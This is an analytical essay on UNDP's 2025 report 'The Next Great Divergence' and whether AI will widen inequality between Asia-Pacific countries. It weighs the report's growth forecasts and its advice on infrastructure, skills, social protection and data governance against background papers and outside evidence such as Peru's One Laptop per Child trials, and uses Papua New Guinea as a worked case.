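# What UNDP's "The Next Great Divergence" Asks Asia-Pacific Governments to Do About AI

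## What the report is and why it expects countries to grow apart

In December 2025, the Asia-Pacific bureau of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN agency that advises governments on development and runs projects with them, published *The Next Great Divergence: Why AI May Widen Inequality Between Countries*. The report argues that some countries will adopt artificial intelligence (AI) much sooner and more fully than others, that the slower ones will also have less protection against its harms, and that gaps between countries in incomes, skills and the quality of government will widen unless governments intervene. It therefore advises governments on digital infrastructure, education and training, competition and social protection.

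The report's principal author is Michael Muthukrishna, a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025). Philip Schellekens, the bureau's chief economist, presented the report at its launch in Bangkok. His slides, also titled *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), set out policy advice in tables by time horizon, sector and a country's capacity level (lower, transitional or higher).

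The report draws on nine background papers by outside experts, which UNDP (2025) issued as a separate volume. Their subjects range from gaps in health data to online gig work in India and Indonesia, and Muthukrishna co-wrote one of them. UNDP states in that volume that each paper gives only its authors' views, and that the findings are not the official position of UNDP or of the member states on its Executive Board. One contributor doubts the forecast on which the main report rests. The main report is not binding. UNDP can advise a government and help pay for a pilot project, but it cannot legislate, and a government that ignores the report breaks no commitment.

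### From the steam engine to AI

The title refers to the Great Divergence, historians' name for the gap in incomes that opened between countries with the Industrial Revolution. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article first published by the Brookings Institution, compares the world in 1800 and 1900. In 1800 most countries were poor, life expectancy was below 40, literacy rarely exceeded 12 per cent, and there was almost no income gap between regions. By 1900 the industrial powers were far richer and their people lived far longer. UNDP's press release for the launch, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), credits technology, trade and development with narrowing the gap for many lower-income countries over the last half-century. Schellekens is more reserved about this "Great Convergence", which his slides describe as "only great for some".

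In the foreword to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes that Britain was already about four times as rich per person as India at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century. If he is right, the two countries did not start out equal, and machines cannot account for the whole gap. The figures also show that a small difference in growth is enough to widen a gap this much, since going from four times to ten times in two centuries required Britain to grow less than half a percentage point a year faster than India.

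AI could push countries apart even though anyone with a phone can reach a chatbot, because people in poorer countries may use it much less. One of Schellekens's spare slides points to this explanation, which the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri gave for earlier technologies in 2018. They separated the adoption lag, which is the number of years before a technology reaches a country, from the intensity gap, which is how much less people there use it than people in rich countries do. Over two centuries the lags shrank while the intensity gaps grew, and incomes diverged. AI fits the pattern so far. UNDP counts 1.2 billion users within three years on its web page for *The Next Great Divergence*, nearly 70 per cent of them in developing countries. So AI has already reached developing countries, but two in three people use it in some high-income economies, compared with about 5 per cent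 in many low-income countries.

UNDP accepts that AI could also narrow the gaps between countries. The report says AI can "help latecomers catch up", according to an Associated Press story in The Star, *AI's impact could worsen gaps between the world's rich and poor* (2025). UNDP has varied in how firmly it predicts divergence. The report's title uses "may", but a preview from the month before, UNDP's *Racing Ahead or Left Behind* (2025), described the divergence as "already upon us" unless countries act. Schellekens told reporters in Geneva that AI "is heralding a new era of rising inequality", as Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025) reported. At the Bangkok launch, however, he said he had no crystal ball and spoke only of "plausible pathways", according to UNDP's *Experts call for people-first AI strategies* (2025). This last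 version is the easiest to defend because it is a conditional warning with no probability attached.

### The capability gap and the vulnerability gap

UNDP's explanation of how the divergence would come about has two parts. The capability gap is the difference between countries in their ability to gain from AI. The vulnerability gap is the difference in their exposure to AI's harms and in their means of absorbing them. Schellekens traces both through people, the economy and government:

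| | Capability gap | Vulnerability gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | Rich countries improve health and skills quickly with AI; poorer ones adopt it piecemeal and miss much of the gain. | Poorer countries lack data registries, so the people most in need may drop out of social protection. |
| Economy | Leading economies take most of the productivity gain; latecomers lack the digital systems to join in. | Rich countries can pay for retraining; Viet Nam or the Philippines may lose jobs without the budget to cushion the loss. |
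| Governance | Advanced administrations detect and answer needs in real time; weaker ones cannot modernise, and lose legitimacy. | Countries with weak regulators come to depend on opaque foreign systems that they cannot audit. |

Asia-Pacific has the widest income range of any world region, with income per head in Singapore nearly two hundred times that in Afghanistan. About a quarter of the region's people are offline. Only one in four urban residents, and fewer than one in five rural ones, can use basic spreadsheet functions. But UNDP notes in the Brookings article that China holds nearly 70 per cent of the world's AI patents, and that six of the region's economies account for more than 3,000 newly funded AI firms. Singapore's Moments of Life government service has cut the time new parents spend on paperwork from about two hours to 15 minutes, while other states are still trying to get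 their citizens connected.

UNDP compares countries using the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s AI Preparedness Index, which scores them on digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. High-income countries score far higher than the rest. However, the data are from 2023, before most of the spread of AI, and the index measures the conditions for using AI rather than its use. Rich countries tend to have better networks, schools and regulators for every purpose, so a low score largely reflects a country's poverty.

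The income and internet figures also show only that countries start from unequal positions, and they would look much the same if AI did not exist. The report needs its argument about intensity of use to conclude that the gap will widen.

Poorer countries have fewer of the office jobs that AI can take over, although UNDP writes in the Brookings article that risks "radiate downward". The World Bank's press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (August 2026) puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, against 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. (Gill's foreword gives higher shares, under a tenth against over a third, with a similar ratio.) But poorer countries lack the means to absorb job losses, such as retraining budgets, and they may also miss out on future jobs. Call centres and entry-level software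 work have been a way into the middle class in several developing economies, and both Gill and Schellekens worry that AI will close it. This seems the better argument for a vulnerability gap, since it concerns how countries catch up and not merely how many people have office jobs now.

### Two percentage points, or hardly anything

UNDP estimates that AI could add around 2 percentage points to the region's annual GDP growth, which it qualifies on its web page with "once scaled". It also expects productivity gains of up to 5 per cent in sectors such as finance and health, and nearly $1 trillion of extra output over a decade for the ASEAN countries of South-East Asia. In his slides, Schellekens notes "huge uncertainty" about the size of such estimates and puts the gain in agriculture below 1 per cent. On these estimates, a farming country would gain less than a banking centre even if it adopted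 AI just as readily.

A regional average doesn't show who gets the growth, but it allows a rough estimate of how far countries could grow apart. If one country gains 2 percentage points of growth a year for ten years and its neighbour gains none, the first pulls ahead by about a fifth. At that rate, the gap between Britain and India that Gill describes would open in under fifty years instead of two hundred.

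Shahid Yusuf, an economist at the Growth Dialogue at George Washington University, does not expect this divergence soon. In the sixth background paper, "The Macroeconomic Consequences of AI", he writes that AI "will in all probability have a minimal impact" on productivity and on the distribution of income within and between Asia-Pacific countries through the 2020s and well into the 2030s.

His case is mainly historical. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Hewlett-Packard had marketed its first desktop machine in 1968, but the productivity gain became clear in American data only in the later 1990s, and it was fading soon after 2000. Firms had already invested in older equipment, and they had to reorganise their work and retrain their staff before the new machines raised productivity. In Asia's developing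 economies, computers contributed very little even during the boom years, when growth came from investment, industrialisation and catching up with foreign technology more broadly.

Yusuf finds that the early evidence on AI is much the same. In the United States, 3 per cent of firms used AI in 2018 and only 4.4 per cent did in 2023–24. A study of 25,000 Danish workers found that chatbots were widely used, but found barely any improvement in earnings or productivity. Developing Asia also has obstacles of its own. Where labour is cheap and capital is expensive, factory owners have little reason to automate. Many small firms have few opportunities to use advanced AI, and skills, reliable power and good training data are all in short supply.

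Yusuf also writes of about 2 extra percentage points of productivity growth a year, but he means what developing Asia could gain from catching up in general, through more capital, borrowed technology and structural change. For AI he cites a much lower range, 0.4 to 0.9 per cent, from the economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief. Schellekens took his chart of growth estimates from work by two of these three. Yusuf prints a chart from the same work and labels it as covering the United States and European countries, which makes it weak support for a forecast about Asia.

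Yusuf's conclusion, however, is close to UNDP's. On his last page he writes that the gains will "undoubtedly" be uneven, with high- and upper-middle-income countries the likely winners, and that disparities among Asia-Pacific countries could widen if economies built on cheap labour fail to adopt the technology. This is hard to reconcile with his claim of a minimal effect on distribution. The most charitable reading is that he expects little to happen for a decade or so and uneven gains after that. If so, he disagrees with UNDP more about the size and timing of the divergence than about its direction.

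Evidence from 2026 contradicts Yusuf on how fast AI spreads but somewhat supports him on how deeply. The World Bank found that one in five small firms surveyed in six developing economies already uses AI chatbots, only modestly below the American share. That is far above Yusuf's 4.4 per cent, though the two figures measure different things. However, the firms mostly use chatbots for looking things up, writing and translation, and seldom change how they operate. Yusuf also said that AI could not do creative and innovative work. This is no longer true, but his argument depended mainly on how slowly organisations change, rather than on what the models can do.

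The bank calculates that, even under the worst-case estimates, AI would lift potential growth in developing economies above its average for the early 2020s. Like UNDP, it also warns that AI could widen the gaps between countries. An independent UN panel gave a similar warning in July, according to The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026). These are projections and warnings, not yet a measured change in the income gap.

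### Which advice survives if Yusuf is right

Much of the advice is not really about AI. In Schellekens's tables, the first twelve months go largely to electricity, internet access, devices and basic training, and the priorities for lower-capacity countries include cheap digital payments and digital identity. All of these bring benefits through ordinary digital services. Yusuf calls "plain vanilla digitalization" the low-hanging fruit for most of developing Asia, and his seven recommendations begin with training in digital and coding skills, followed by infrastructure.

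The safeguards are justified whether or not AI raises national productivity, because an automated welfare system that wrongly refuses a claim does the same harm either way. Governments already use such systems, so privacy law, procurement rules and a route of appeal make sense now. Some small AI projects can also be justified without a growth forecast. An education ministry could defend Ghana's Rori tutor, for example, on its test results. The tutor works by text message on basic phones and, according to the World Bank, produced nearly a full year of mathematics learning for as little as $5 a student.

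The forecast matters a great deal for decisions about compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Schellekens's tables list investment in compute, local data centres and the energy to run them as steps for governments to take within one to two years. Yusuf thinks existing infrastructure might be enough for most upper-middle-income countries until 2030. He adds that data centres can become obsolete in seven years, employ few people, many of them expatriates, and bring meagre gains unless local businesses build on them. Gill, who is far more hopeful about AI than Yusuf, also sees no need for massive spending on data centres and would have countries buy cloud services from several foreign suppliers. Yusuf recommends tax breaks for AI companies despite his own forecast, but these carry the same risk because they pay off only if the demand arrives.

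Even the safe measures use money that could go to clinics and roads. If a government believed UNDP's 2 points, it might reasonably borrow to connect its villages early. If it believed Yusuf, it would build the same network, but only as fast as payments, schooling and ordinary public services could justify.

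## What it asks governments to build: infrastructure and skills

In his launch slides for the UNDP report, Schellekens gives governments five steps. First, they list the infrastructure, talent, rules, incentives and partnerships they will need. Second, they assess their readiness by taking a baseline, looking for the shortages that hold back everything else, and setting targets. Third, they work on hard levers, such as power, internet, devices, computing and data storage, and on soft levers, such as skills, institutions, rules and safeguards. Fourth, they turn pilots into national services, for instance by connecting schools and clinics. Fifth, they track who has access, who uses the services, how often the services fail and how many people appeal, with separate figures for different groups.

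Schellekens spreads the tasks over five years:

| Period | Aim | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 months | Quick wins and foundations | Expand electricity, internet and devices; set up a task force on AI inclusion; try out an exclusion dashboard; begin basic AI literacy and ethics training; revise procurement guidelines and data laws |
| 1 to 2 years | Larger capacity, lasting inclusion | Invest in compute, local data centres and energy; put AI inclusion targets in national plans; measure exclusion in digital programmes; set up data governance bodies; cooperate with neighbours on hard levers |
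| 3 to 5 years | Mature policy, sustained impact | Improve the inclusion measures; enforce better regulation; extend successful pilots; secure sustainable finance for capability building; keep revising the strategy |

The exclusion dashboard is presumably a set of regularly updated figures on who is missing out. The first-year tasks differ greatly in size. A ministry can rewrite its procurement guidelines in a few months, but extending a power grid takes many years, so "expand electricity" can only mean starting that work in the first year.

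### Three levels or four categories

A government's first tasks also depend on its capacity. For lower-capacity countries, Schellekens lists power, connections, devices, cheap payments, digital identity, mass literacy and AI tools for frontline services that keep working when the network fails. Transitional countries should close the remaining gaps in coverage, turn pilots into national systems, train more of their own people and avoid vendor lock-in (dependence on one supplier that is costly to leave). Higher-capacity countries already have basic access, so they should work on safety, competition and building tools that their neighbours can adopt.

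His table of priorities names no countries. Shen Zhou and Xufeng Zhu do name some in UNDP's second background paper, on human security (people's safety in daily life, as opposed to the safety of states). They judge countries by four capacities: to run AI systems, to spread the gains from one sector to others, to protect people from the disruption, and to steer their own long-term development. This gives four categories, which only roughly match UNDP's levels:

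| Category | Countries named | First priority | Nearest UNDP level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive implementation | Republic of Korea, Singapore | Combine innovation with protection and support other countries | Higher |
| Active implementation, weaker safeguards | India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | Social protection and domestic AI capability | Transitional |
| Good plans, limited implementation | Viet Nam, Philippines, Lao PDR | Digital infrastructure and the capacity to carry plans out | Transitional |
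| Low capacity throughout | None | Basic infrastructure and institutions, with outside help | Lower |

The four categories are more useful in the middle of the range, where a single "transitional" roadmap would give Malaysia and Lao PDR much the same advice. Malaysian factories have adopted foreign AI quickly, so Malaysia needs to protect its workers and depend less on foreign suppliers' decisions. Lao PDR has a strategy but little money or equipment to carry it out.

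However, Zhou and Zhu publish no scores or cut-offs, and they admit that their grouping is very general. They place China as a whole in the top category but find Chinese provinces that belong in each of the other three. They are also unsure what strengths the third category has. They advise its members to build on "existing social protection strengths", but Schellekens cites two of those members, Viet Nam and the Philippines, as examples of countries without the budget to cushion job losses. The Philippine government would want to know which of them is right before deciding what to fund first.

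### Power, signal and data centres

For places with poor networks, Schellekens recommends AI that works offline. In the Brookings article he suggests using it on feature phones, the cheap handsets with few apps, to sort patients by urgency or advise farmers. A tablet or a good smartphone can store a small AI model and run it without a connection, but a feature phone is too weak for that, so its owner has to text or call a computer elsewhere. That works without internet access, but it still needs a phone signal and a charged battery.

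In the fifth background paper, Muthukrishna and Iyad Rahwan, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, propose satellite internet and community-run networks for remote areas. They also point to Bhutan, where local agricultural offices pass on AI-generated advice to farmers who have no smartphone. This seems the most practical of the three for a poor country, since one connected office can serve many households. However, it depends on the official being there and knowing the farmers. Muthukrishna and Rahwan also want governments to invest in data centres, cloud services and fast mobile networks, and donors to treat these as they treat roads.

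Local data centres are the most expensive item in the second period and, as Yusuf's and Gill's objections suggest, the most doubtful. They also harm the environment. Schellekens cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will use nearly three times as much electricity and twice as much water in 2030. Xian Hu, Chen Fang and Jian Zhang report in the background paper on climate that Google's data centres in Finland ran on up to 97 per cent carbon-free energy in 2023, while the figure for comparable ones in parts of Asia was between 4 and 18 per cent. Malaysia's water regulator said in 2025 that it had approved fewer than 18 per cent of the applications from 101 data centres in the south of the peninsula because it feared for the public supply.

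Hu and her co-authors suggest that governments require data centres above 10 megawatts to get half their power from renewable sources by 2030, with a tax credit worth 30 per cent of the investment to help pay for it. They would also cap water use according to what each area can spare, and have governments pay 20 to 30 per cent of the cost of installing better cooling. These rules are sensible for Malaysia, which already has the data centres and can bargain with their owners, but of little use to a country that is still trying to get electricity to its clinics.

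### Skills and the lesson of One Laptop per Child

Zhou and Zhu argue that countries need infrastructure and digital skills at the same time. Without infrastructure, people cannot use even simple AI applications, and without digital literacy, new infrastructure is more likely to deepen inequality than to reduce it. They use "digital literacy" to mean knowing what AI can do, where it fails and how to take part in decisions about it. Programmes to teach these skills are still small. AI Ready ASEAN, which they cite, aims to reach 5.5 million people, under 1 per cent of South-East Asia's population.

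Officials need different skills than the public does. Muthukrishna and Rahwan ask whether a city that buys an AI traffic system has staff who know what to ask about its performance and biases, and whether a health service can test a diagnostic tool on its own patients. They propose training for civil servants and regulators, and secondments to agencies such as Singapore's GovTech. These are among the cheapest proposals in the background papers and probably among the most valuable, because a few competent buyers can prevent an expensive mistake.

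Schellekens bases his case for skills on One Laptop per Child, a programme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab that supplied cheap laptops to pupils in 40 countries. He writes in the Brookings article that the laptops arrived without trained teachers, good local content or reliable connections, and that pupils often misused them or left them unused. He therefore wants governments to put human capital first by teaching computer science, training civil servants and building AI literacy across society.

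The best evidence on this comes from Peru, which bought 902,000 of the laptops and assigned some of them to rural primary schools at random. Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied 318 schools after 15 months. Computers per pupil had risen from 0.12 to 1.18 in the participating schools, and children used computers much more in class and at home. The researchers found no effect on test scores in mathematics or language.

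Fifteen months may be too short for teachers to change how they teach, so a second team, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, followed a different set of 531 schools for about ten years in *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024). Of these, 296 were randomly assigned to the programme and 235 to a comparison group. By the end of 2009, nearly every child in the programme schools had a laptop, loaded with some 200 e-books and 39 applications. The comparison schools later received some laptops too, but never more than 0.4 per pupil on average.

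*The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), by the same team, rules out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations in the second-grade national exams. A gain of that size would lift a typical child about two places in a group of a hundred. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by 1 percentage point. The laptops had no effect on whether children finished primary or secondary school or went to university. Pupils became better at using these laptops but hardly better at using other computers, and their internet skills did not improve.

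This supports Schellekens on hardware but raises doubts about his position on training. Besides handing out laptops, Peru gave solar panels to schools that had no electricity and planned a 40-hour course for teachers. In the comparison schools, 28 per cent of teachers reported training on the laptops, and the share was 35 percentage points higher in the programme schools. Yet the trained teachers' digital skills were no better, and use of computers in class rose only a little. If the first year's "AI literacy and ethics training" is a one-week course, there is no reason to expect better results from it.

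No group of schools in the trial received better training, so the trial cannot show how much difference it would have made. The laptops also had no internet access. Cueto and colleagues cite a study by Lakdawala and others of Peruvian schools that did get connected, where test scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations after one year but by 0.06 to 0.11 after five. Internet access was not randomly assigned, so this evidence is weaker than the trial's, but it suggests that a connection can be worth having if schools get several years to learn how to use it.

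### Can phones let a country skip stages?

Unlike a school laptop, a chatbot can run on a phone that many people already own, and if it talks, its user does not need to read well or know English. Muthukrishna and Rahwan imagine a villager in the highlands of Papua New Guinea who describes her symptoms to a voice assistant on a basic smartphone instead of travelling for hours to see a doctor. They think a health worker with a tablet could provide a significant part of primary care without a full clinic in every village.

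Some field evidence supports "The Next Great Divergence." Ghana's text-message tutor, Rori, costs as little as $5 a pupil, while Peru paid about $200 for each laptop. The small firms in the bank's survey took up chatbots without waiting for a national roadmap. Schellekens also cites Mongolia, where AI credit scoring has led to more than $70 million in loans to nearly 4,000 businesses. Of the three, only Rori offers evidence that people benefited as intended, because the survey measures chatbot use and the Mongolian figure measures lending.

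Zhou and Zhu accept that countries may leapfrog some stages, but doubt that many can skip ordinary infrastructure that decades of development have failed to provide. Bhutan's experience supports their doubt. When it introduced AI screening for tuberculosis, many rural health posts lacked a connection or staff who could use the tools. In Brunei, a far richer country, older and rural people hesitated to use the national health app's AI features until the government sent people out to teach them.

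The two sides are partly talking about different stages. A phone can spare someone a journey or a form in a foreign language, but it needs electricity, and advice to see a nurse is useless if there is no nurse. The optimists have a good point about skills. Schellekens's main evidence of a skills gap is that few rural people can use a spreadsheet, but nobody needs that skill to ask a question aloud. They do need to be able to tell when the answer is wrong, which a spreadsheet test does not measure.

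### Five questions for the first year

A proposal is concrete if it specifies who will act, by when, with what money, towards what measurable target, and what follows if they miss it. Schellekens's table gives its first-year tasks a twelve-month deadline but none of the other four details. A government could complete the electricity task by connecting a single village, and the task-force one by appointing a group that never reports back. The table comes from launch slides, so these omissions are not evidence that the main report leaves out the same details.

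Schellekens can reasonably reply that his fifth step calls for time-bound targets with budgets, so he expects each government to supply the missing answers, and that no single target could suit both Singapore and Afghanistan. But a government that sets itself an easy target, or none, can still say it is following the roadmap.

The climate paper shows that regional advice can be more specific. Its renewable energy rule says which data centres must comply, by what date and to what level, and the tax credit provides some of the money. The paper also suggests fining companies up to 5 per cent of annual revenue if they fail to disclose where their minerals come from. But such rules are easier to write for a few large companies than for a rural power programme, where the government has to do the work itself and nobody can fine it.

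### Papua New Guinea

Papua New Guinea, with about 10 million people, would almost certainly count as a lower-capacity country. Muthukrishna and Rahwan list it with Lao PDR among the countries still building digital foundations and describe its health facilities as sparse.

Papua New Guinea does have AI policies, at least in draft. In February 2026 the government published a *Citizen Guide* (2026) to its proposed framework for using AI in public services. In March it put a national strategy out for consultation, according to the PNG Ministry of Information and Communications Technology's *Release of Draft National Sovereign Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Officials were still developing a national strategy in June, David reports in *PNG Developing AI Strategy to Tackle Misinformation* (2026).

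The PNG Government's draft *National Sovereign Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation Strategy* (2026) acknowledges that agencies, state-owned companies and private operators have each built their own systems, which duplicate one another and often cannot exchange data. Under the draft, any use of AI would rest on shared networks, digital identity and payments, much as UNDP advises. Its claims about the rewards are less careful. In his foreword, the prime minister, James Marape, speaks of an economy of 500 billion kina, up from about 125 billion today. His own government's modelling projects that the strategy will add between 1 and 3 billion kina a year once it is mature, less than 1 per cent of that increase.

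The country has also started on UNDP's second period before finishing the first. In August 2026 the technology company Datec opened what Jimal (2026), in *Datec Launches Kumul Cloud Infinity*, calls the country's first sovereign cloud and AI data centre. The centre may help ministries keep their data in the country, but it doesn't help clinics that have no electricity.

To follow the roadmap, the government would first need to count the clinics and schools in each province that have electricity, a signal and a working device. Nobody could connect every clinic and school in twelve months, but the government could choose a few dozen clinics and give each one solar power, a satellite link, a tablet and a trained health worker. It could then test the kind of voice assistant that Muthukrishna and Rahwan imagine, though in a country with about 800 languages most patients would have to use it in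 a second language. A fair target would be based on the share of these clinics where everything still works at the end of the year. If that share is too low, the treasury could hold back money for the next group until someone has found out why.

The task force is harder to justify. The draft already lists too many separate bodies as a problem, so it might be better to give the job to the existing department and involve the state-owned companies that run the networks. The exclusion dashboard, though, looks urgent, because the draft requires all shared government services to check identity through SevisPass, the national digital identity. People without a SevisPass could lose access to several services at once, and the government should know how many there are and where they live before it makes the rule binding.

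### Who pays

Papua New Guinea has found some outside help. The Australian High Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkits for the Pacific* (2026) announces about A$420,000 for guides to the safe use of AI, intended for Pacific island countries in general. The more likely source of funding for cables and towers is Australia's infrastructure fund for the Pacific. Telecompaper's *PNG and Australia review progress on digital partnership initiatives* reports that the fund's chief executive took part in talks on connectivity in Port Moresby. Those talks do not guarantee funding, and the country would have to repay any loan from future revenue.

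The roadmap does not solve the funding problem. In Schellekens's timetable, the first task that mentions finance comes in years three to five and concerns capability building, but the largest bills, for electricity and internet access, start in the first year. He lists "sustainable financing" among the priorities for lower-capacity countries but gives no source or amount. Zhou and Zhu write that infrastructure on this scale will require new funding models, which have so far "proved elusive".

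The other background papers offer partial answers. Hu and her co-authors favour tax breaks, subsidies and green bonds, and want private partners to pay at least 20 per cent of the cost of digital literacy programmes. These incentives might attract investors to a data centre near a city, but companies have little reason to invest in a village where few people can pay. Muthukrishna and Rahwan look to donors and development banks for the initial investment. They warn that such projects tend to fail once the donor leaves, and suggest that farmers might pay a small subscription after a free trial, or that savings elsewhere in the health service might cover the cost of a medical tool. But some of the people the policy is meant to help would have to pay the subscription, and the health service would have to make the savings before it could spend them on the tool.

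Peru's laptops were first advertised at $100 but cost about $200 each, or roughly two-fifths of what the country spent on a primary pupil in a year. From 2014 the number of laptops per pupil in the programme schools began to fall, as machines broke or went missing. A ministry that plans to send tablets and solar panels to its clinics should therefore budget for repairs and replacements before it orders them.

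## How it would protect people: social protection, data governance and AI regulation

Networks and training would mainly help countries gain from AI. To protect people from its harms, governments also need to support those who lose work, keep better records of people whom automated systems overlook, and regulate the systems themselves. Schellekens and the background papers offer much more on data and regulation than on lost income.

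### Who could lose work

UNDP warns that women's jobs are nearly twice as exposed to automation as men's. Worldwide figures from the International Labour Organization and NASK, a Polish research institute, show a similar ratio. Drawing on nearly 30,000 job descriptions, they put 4.7 per cent of women's jobs in the highest-risk category, according to Global Issues' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025). Feminism in India's *New UN Report Finds That Women's Jobs Face Greater Threats* (2025) gives 4.6 per cent for women and 2.4 per cent for men. The nearly twofold gap therefore applies to a small group of jobs, many of them clerical. Among all jobs that generative AI might displace, the gap is smaller, with 27.6 per cent of women's jobs and 21.1 per cent of men's at risk.

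UN News (2025) reports that the highest-risk category covers 9.6 per cent of women's employment in high-income countries, nearly three times the share for men. These figures suggest that women in Singapore are at greater risk than women in Lao PDR, though Singapore can better afford to retrain them. UNDP's web page gives conflicting figures for the share of surveyed firms that expect job losses alongside new roles. The text gives 75 per cent, while an infographic beside it gives one in four. *AI race is faster than countries can adapt, threatening greater global inequality* (Davies, 2025) also reports one in four.

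UNDP's warning about workers aged 22 to 25 matches a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which suggests that AI could hurt younger workers in highly exposed jobs, while older and more skilled ones may benefit. Schellekens, who shows the study in his slides, cautions that it relies on American data, though he thinks the pattern holds more widely. If firms are hiring fewer beginners, unemployment insurance will not help much, because someone who has never had a job has usually paid no contributions. According to UNDP, Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Digital Futures Lab in India and co-wrote the background paper on governance, said at the launch that entry-level jobs, where people learn a profession, are disappearing. She said that governments must rethink apprenticeships as well as expand social protection.

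### Insurance for people without an employer

About 88 per cent of jobs in India and 59.4 per cent in Indonesia are informal. They typically come without unemployment insurance, health benefits or a pension. In the background paper on online gig work, Sarayu Natarajan and colleagues at the Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, expect AI to displace mainly formal workers, some of whom may then have to take informal work and lose their insurance just when they need it. But research on this is limited, and the researchers note that Brazilian data from earlier automation suggest a minimal effect.

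The action tables in Schellekens's slides don't include income support or unemployment insurance. The nearest item is "targeted support" for lower-capacity countries, which is vague. *Without strong policies, AI may widen inequalities in Asia-Pacific, UNDP warns* (Hanung, 2025) reports that the main report does urge countries like Indonesia to protect people from the risk of unemployment. But an official who worked from the tables alone would plan for training and not for how people will support themselves while they train.

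In a paper on social protection, UNDP's Asia-Pacific bureau argued for acting early because governments had repeatedly scrambled to introduce emergency cash transfers during shocks, which often magnified the weaknesses of their national systems (UNDP, 2023). A government that waits for AI to cause job losses before it designs a benefit would probably run into the same problem.

Natarajan and colleagues are more specific, but they cover only people who find work through online platforms. They compared job postings from before and after the release of generative AI tools, for tasks that AI does well and tasks it does less well. Demand for the tasks AI does well weakened slightly, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.265). They also interviewed 12 experts and a few freelancers aged 20 to 30. This is weak evidence that freelancers have lost work to AI, but most of the paper's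 advice doesn't depend on it, because freelancers lack insurance whether or not AI takes their jobs.

They want governments to:

- recognise online gig workers as a distinct category in labour law;
- create a social protection scheme for them that includes health insurance;
- count them in labour force surveys, by gender, region and skill;
- subsidise retraining that leads to nationally recognised certificates, with courses for women that fit around domestic work.

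Platforms should disclose all their fees and offer clear contracts, and workers should bargain collectively. The survey is the obvious first step, because it is cheap and a ministry cannot estimate the cost of an insurance scheme without knowing how many people would join. Legal recognition alone does little. India defined gig workers in its labour codes of 2019 and 2020, but the authors find "negligible consideration" there for those who work online.

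Health insurance pays hospital bills, but it doesn't help freelancers pay rent when they can't find work. Unemployment insurance would be hard to run for them because their income varies so much that an insurer could hardly tell whether someone had lost their livelihood or just had a slow month. One Indonesian worker, for example, earned $200 to $300 from a domestic client for work that might bring $600 to $900 from a foreign one. A cash payment to every household below a certain income would suit freelancers better because they wouldn't have to prove that a job had ended.

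Natarajan and her co-authors answer only one of the five questions, which is who should act. They set no date, budget or target, and a platform that ignored them would at most miss out on an endorsement or a public contract.

A benefit also has to reach the people who qualify for it. Zheng Liang and colleagues report in the background paper on public services that when Malaysia introduced AI systems for social security, many low-income people in Sabah and Sarawak struggled to apply for unemployment benefits because they were unfamiliar with the system's language and how it worked. To pay poor households automatically, a government needs records that show which households are poor.

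### How someone disappears from the data

Algorithmic exclusion means that an AI system serves people badly or misses them because too little data exists about people like them. In *Seeing the Unseen*, the first background paper, Tucker and Clement explain how this happens when people apply for loans.

A lender can use a model trained on earlier borrowers' records to predict whether an applicant will repay, but it must also work out which records belong to the applicant. In countries without a universal identifier, such as the United States, data brokers match records using names, addresses, phone numbers and emails. This works less well for poor people, who move and change numbers more often, and for minorities, whose names officials and firms are more likely to misspell. Someone who has run a market stall for twenty years may also have no digital record of it.

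The lender must then judge her by patterns in other people's data. Davies reports that credit models trained mainly on urban men have misclassified women entrepreneurs and rural farmers as high-risk. A woman who is refused a loan cannot build a repayment record, so developers will have no more data about her when they train the next model.

Tucker and Clement see national identity numbers as a partial remedy. If all of a person's records carry the same number, a lender can match them without guessing, and can add evidence such as online purchases or satellite images of a farmer's crops. India's Aadhaar system, which links a 12-digit number to each resident's biometric data, had enrolled more than 1.3 billion people by 2024. But some people have trouble enrolling in or using identity systems. Aadhaar could not verify some Indians' biometrics, some indigenous Filipinos lacked the papers they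 needed to enrol, and Japanese cardholders must visit an office to renew their cards, which is hard for people who cannot easily leave home.

An identity number also doesn't give its holder a financial record. Indian public services often attach benefits to the registered head of the household, who is frequently a man, according to Liang and colleagues, and many women have no account of their own. Even if such a woman has an Aadhaar number, a lender may find no record of her earnings because they appear under her husband's name.

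Some AI tools avoid much of the problem because they need no personal history. Tucker and Clement describe a device that photographs the retina and shows within 60 seconds whether diabetes has damaged it. The patient needs no credit record, email address or identity number. However, developers trained one such device on British and American data and another on data from Singaporeans, so these devices may work less well for other populations. The scan is also meant for people who know they have diabetes, and in South-East Asia more than half of cases are undiagnosed.

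### Counting people without watching them

Schellekens relies on the exclusion dashboard to find the missing people. Data governance bodies and inclusion targets would follow. Lower-capacity countries would have a "light" version of the dashboard.

The dashboard will fail if officials fill it only from the systems they want to check. A digital identity database can show how many people have enrolled but not how many have never tried. To count those people, a government needs an outside source such as a census or household survey, and in some places these are rare. Aneja, Gupta and John warn that some critical data may be collected only once a decade. South Korea's Digital Divide Index, which Liang and colleagues recommend, is a practical model. Each year it measures differences in digital access and skills between regions and groups, so a ministry can see whether older people, for example,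 are catching up.

More complete records also give the state more power over the people in them. Tucker and Clement acknowledge that a file linking someone's identity number to medical records, voter registration and purchases threatens privacy far more than one with only a number and a photograph. Such a file is also a more valuable target for hackers. Governments may later use the data in ways nobody agreed to. Liang and colleagues give the example of South Korea, whose government gave a private company about 170 million facial images in 2021 for AI-based immigration screening. Civil rights groups took the matter to court.

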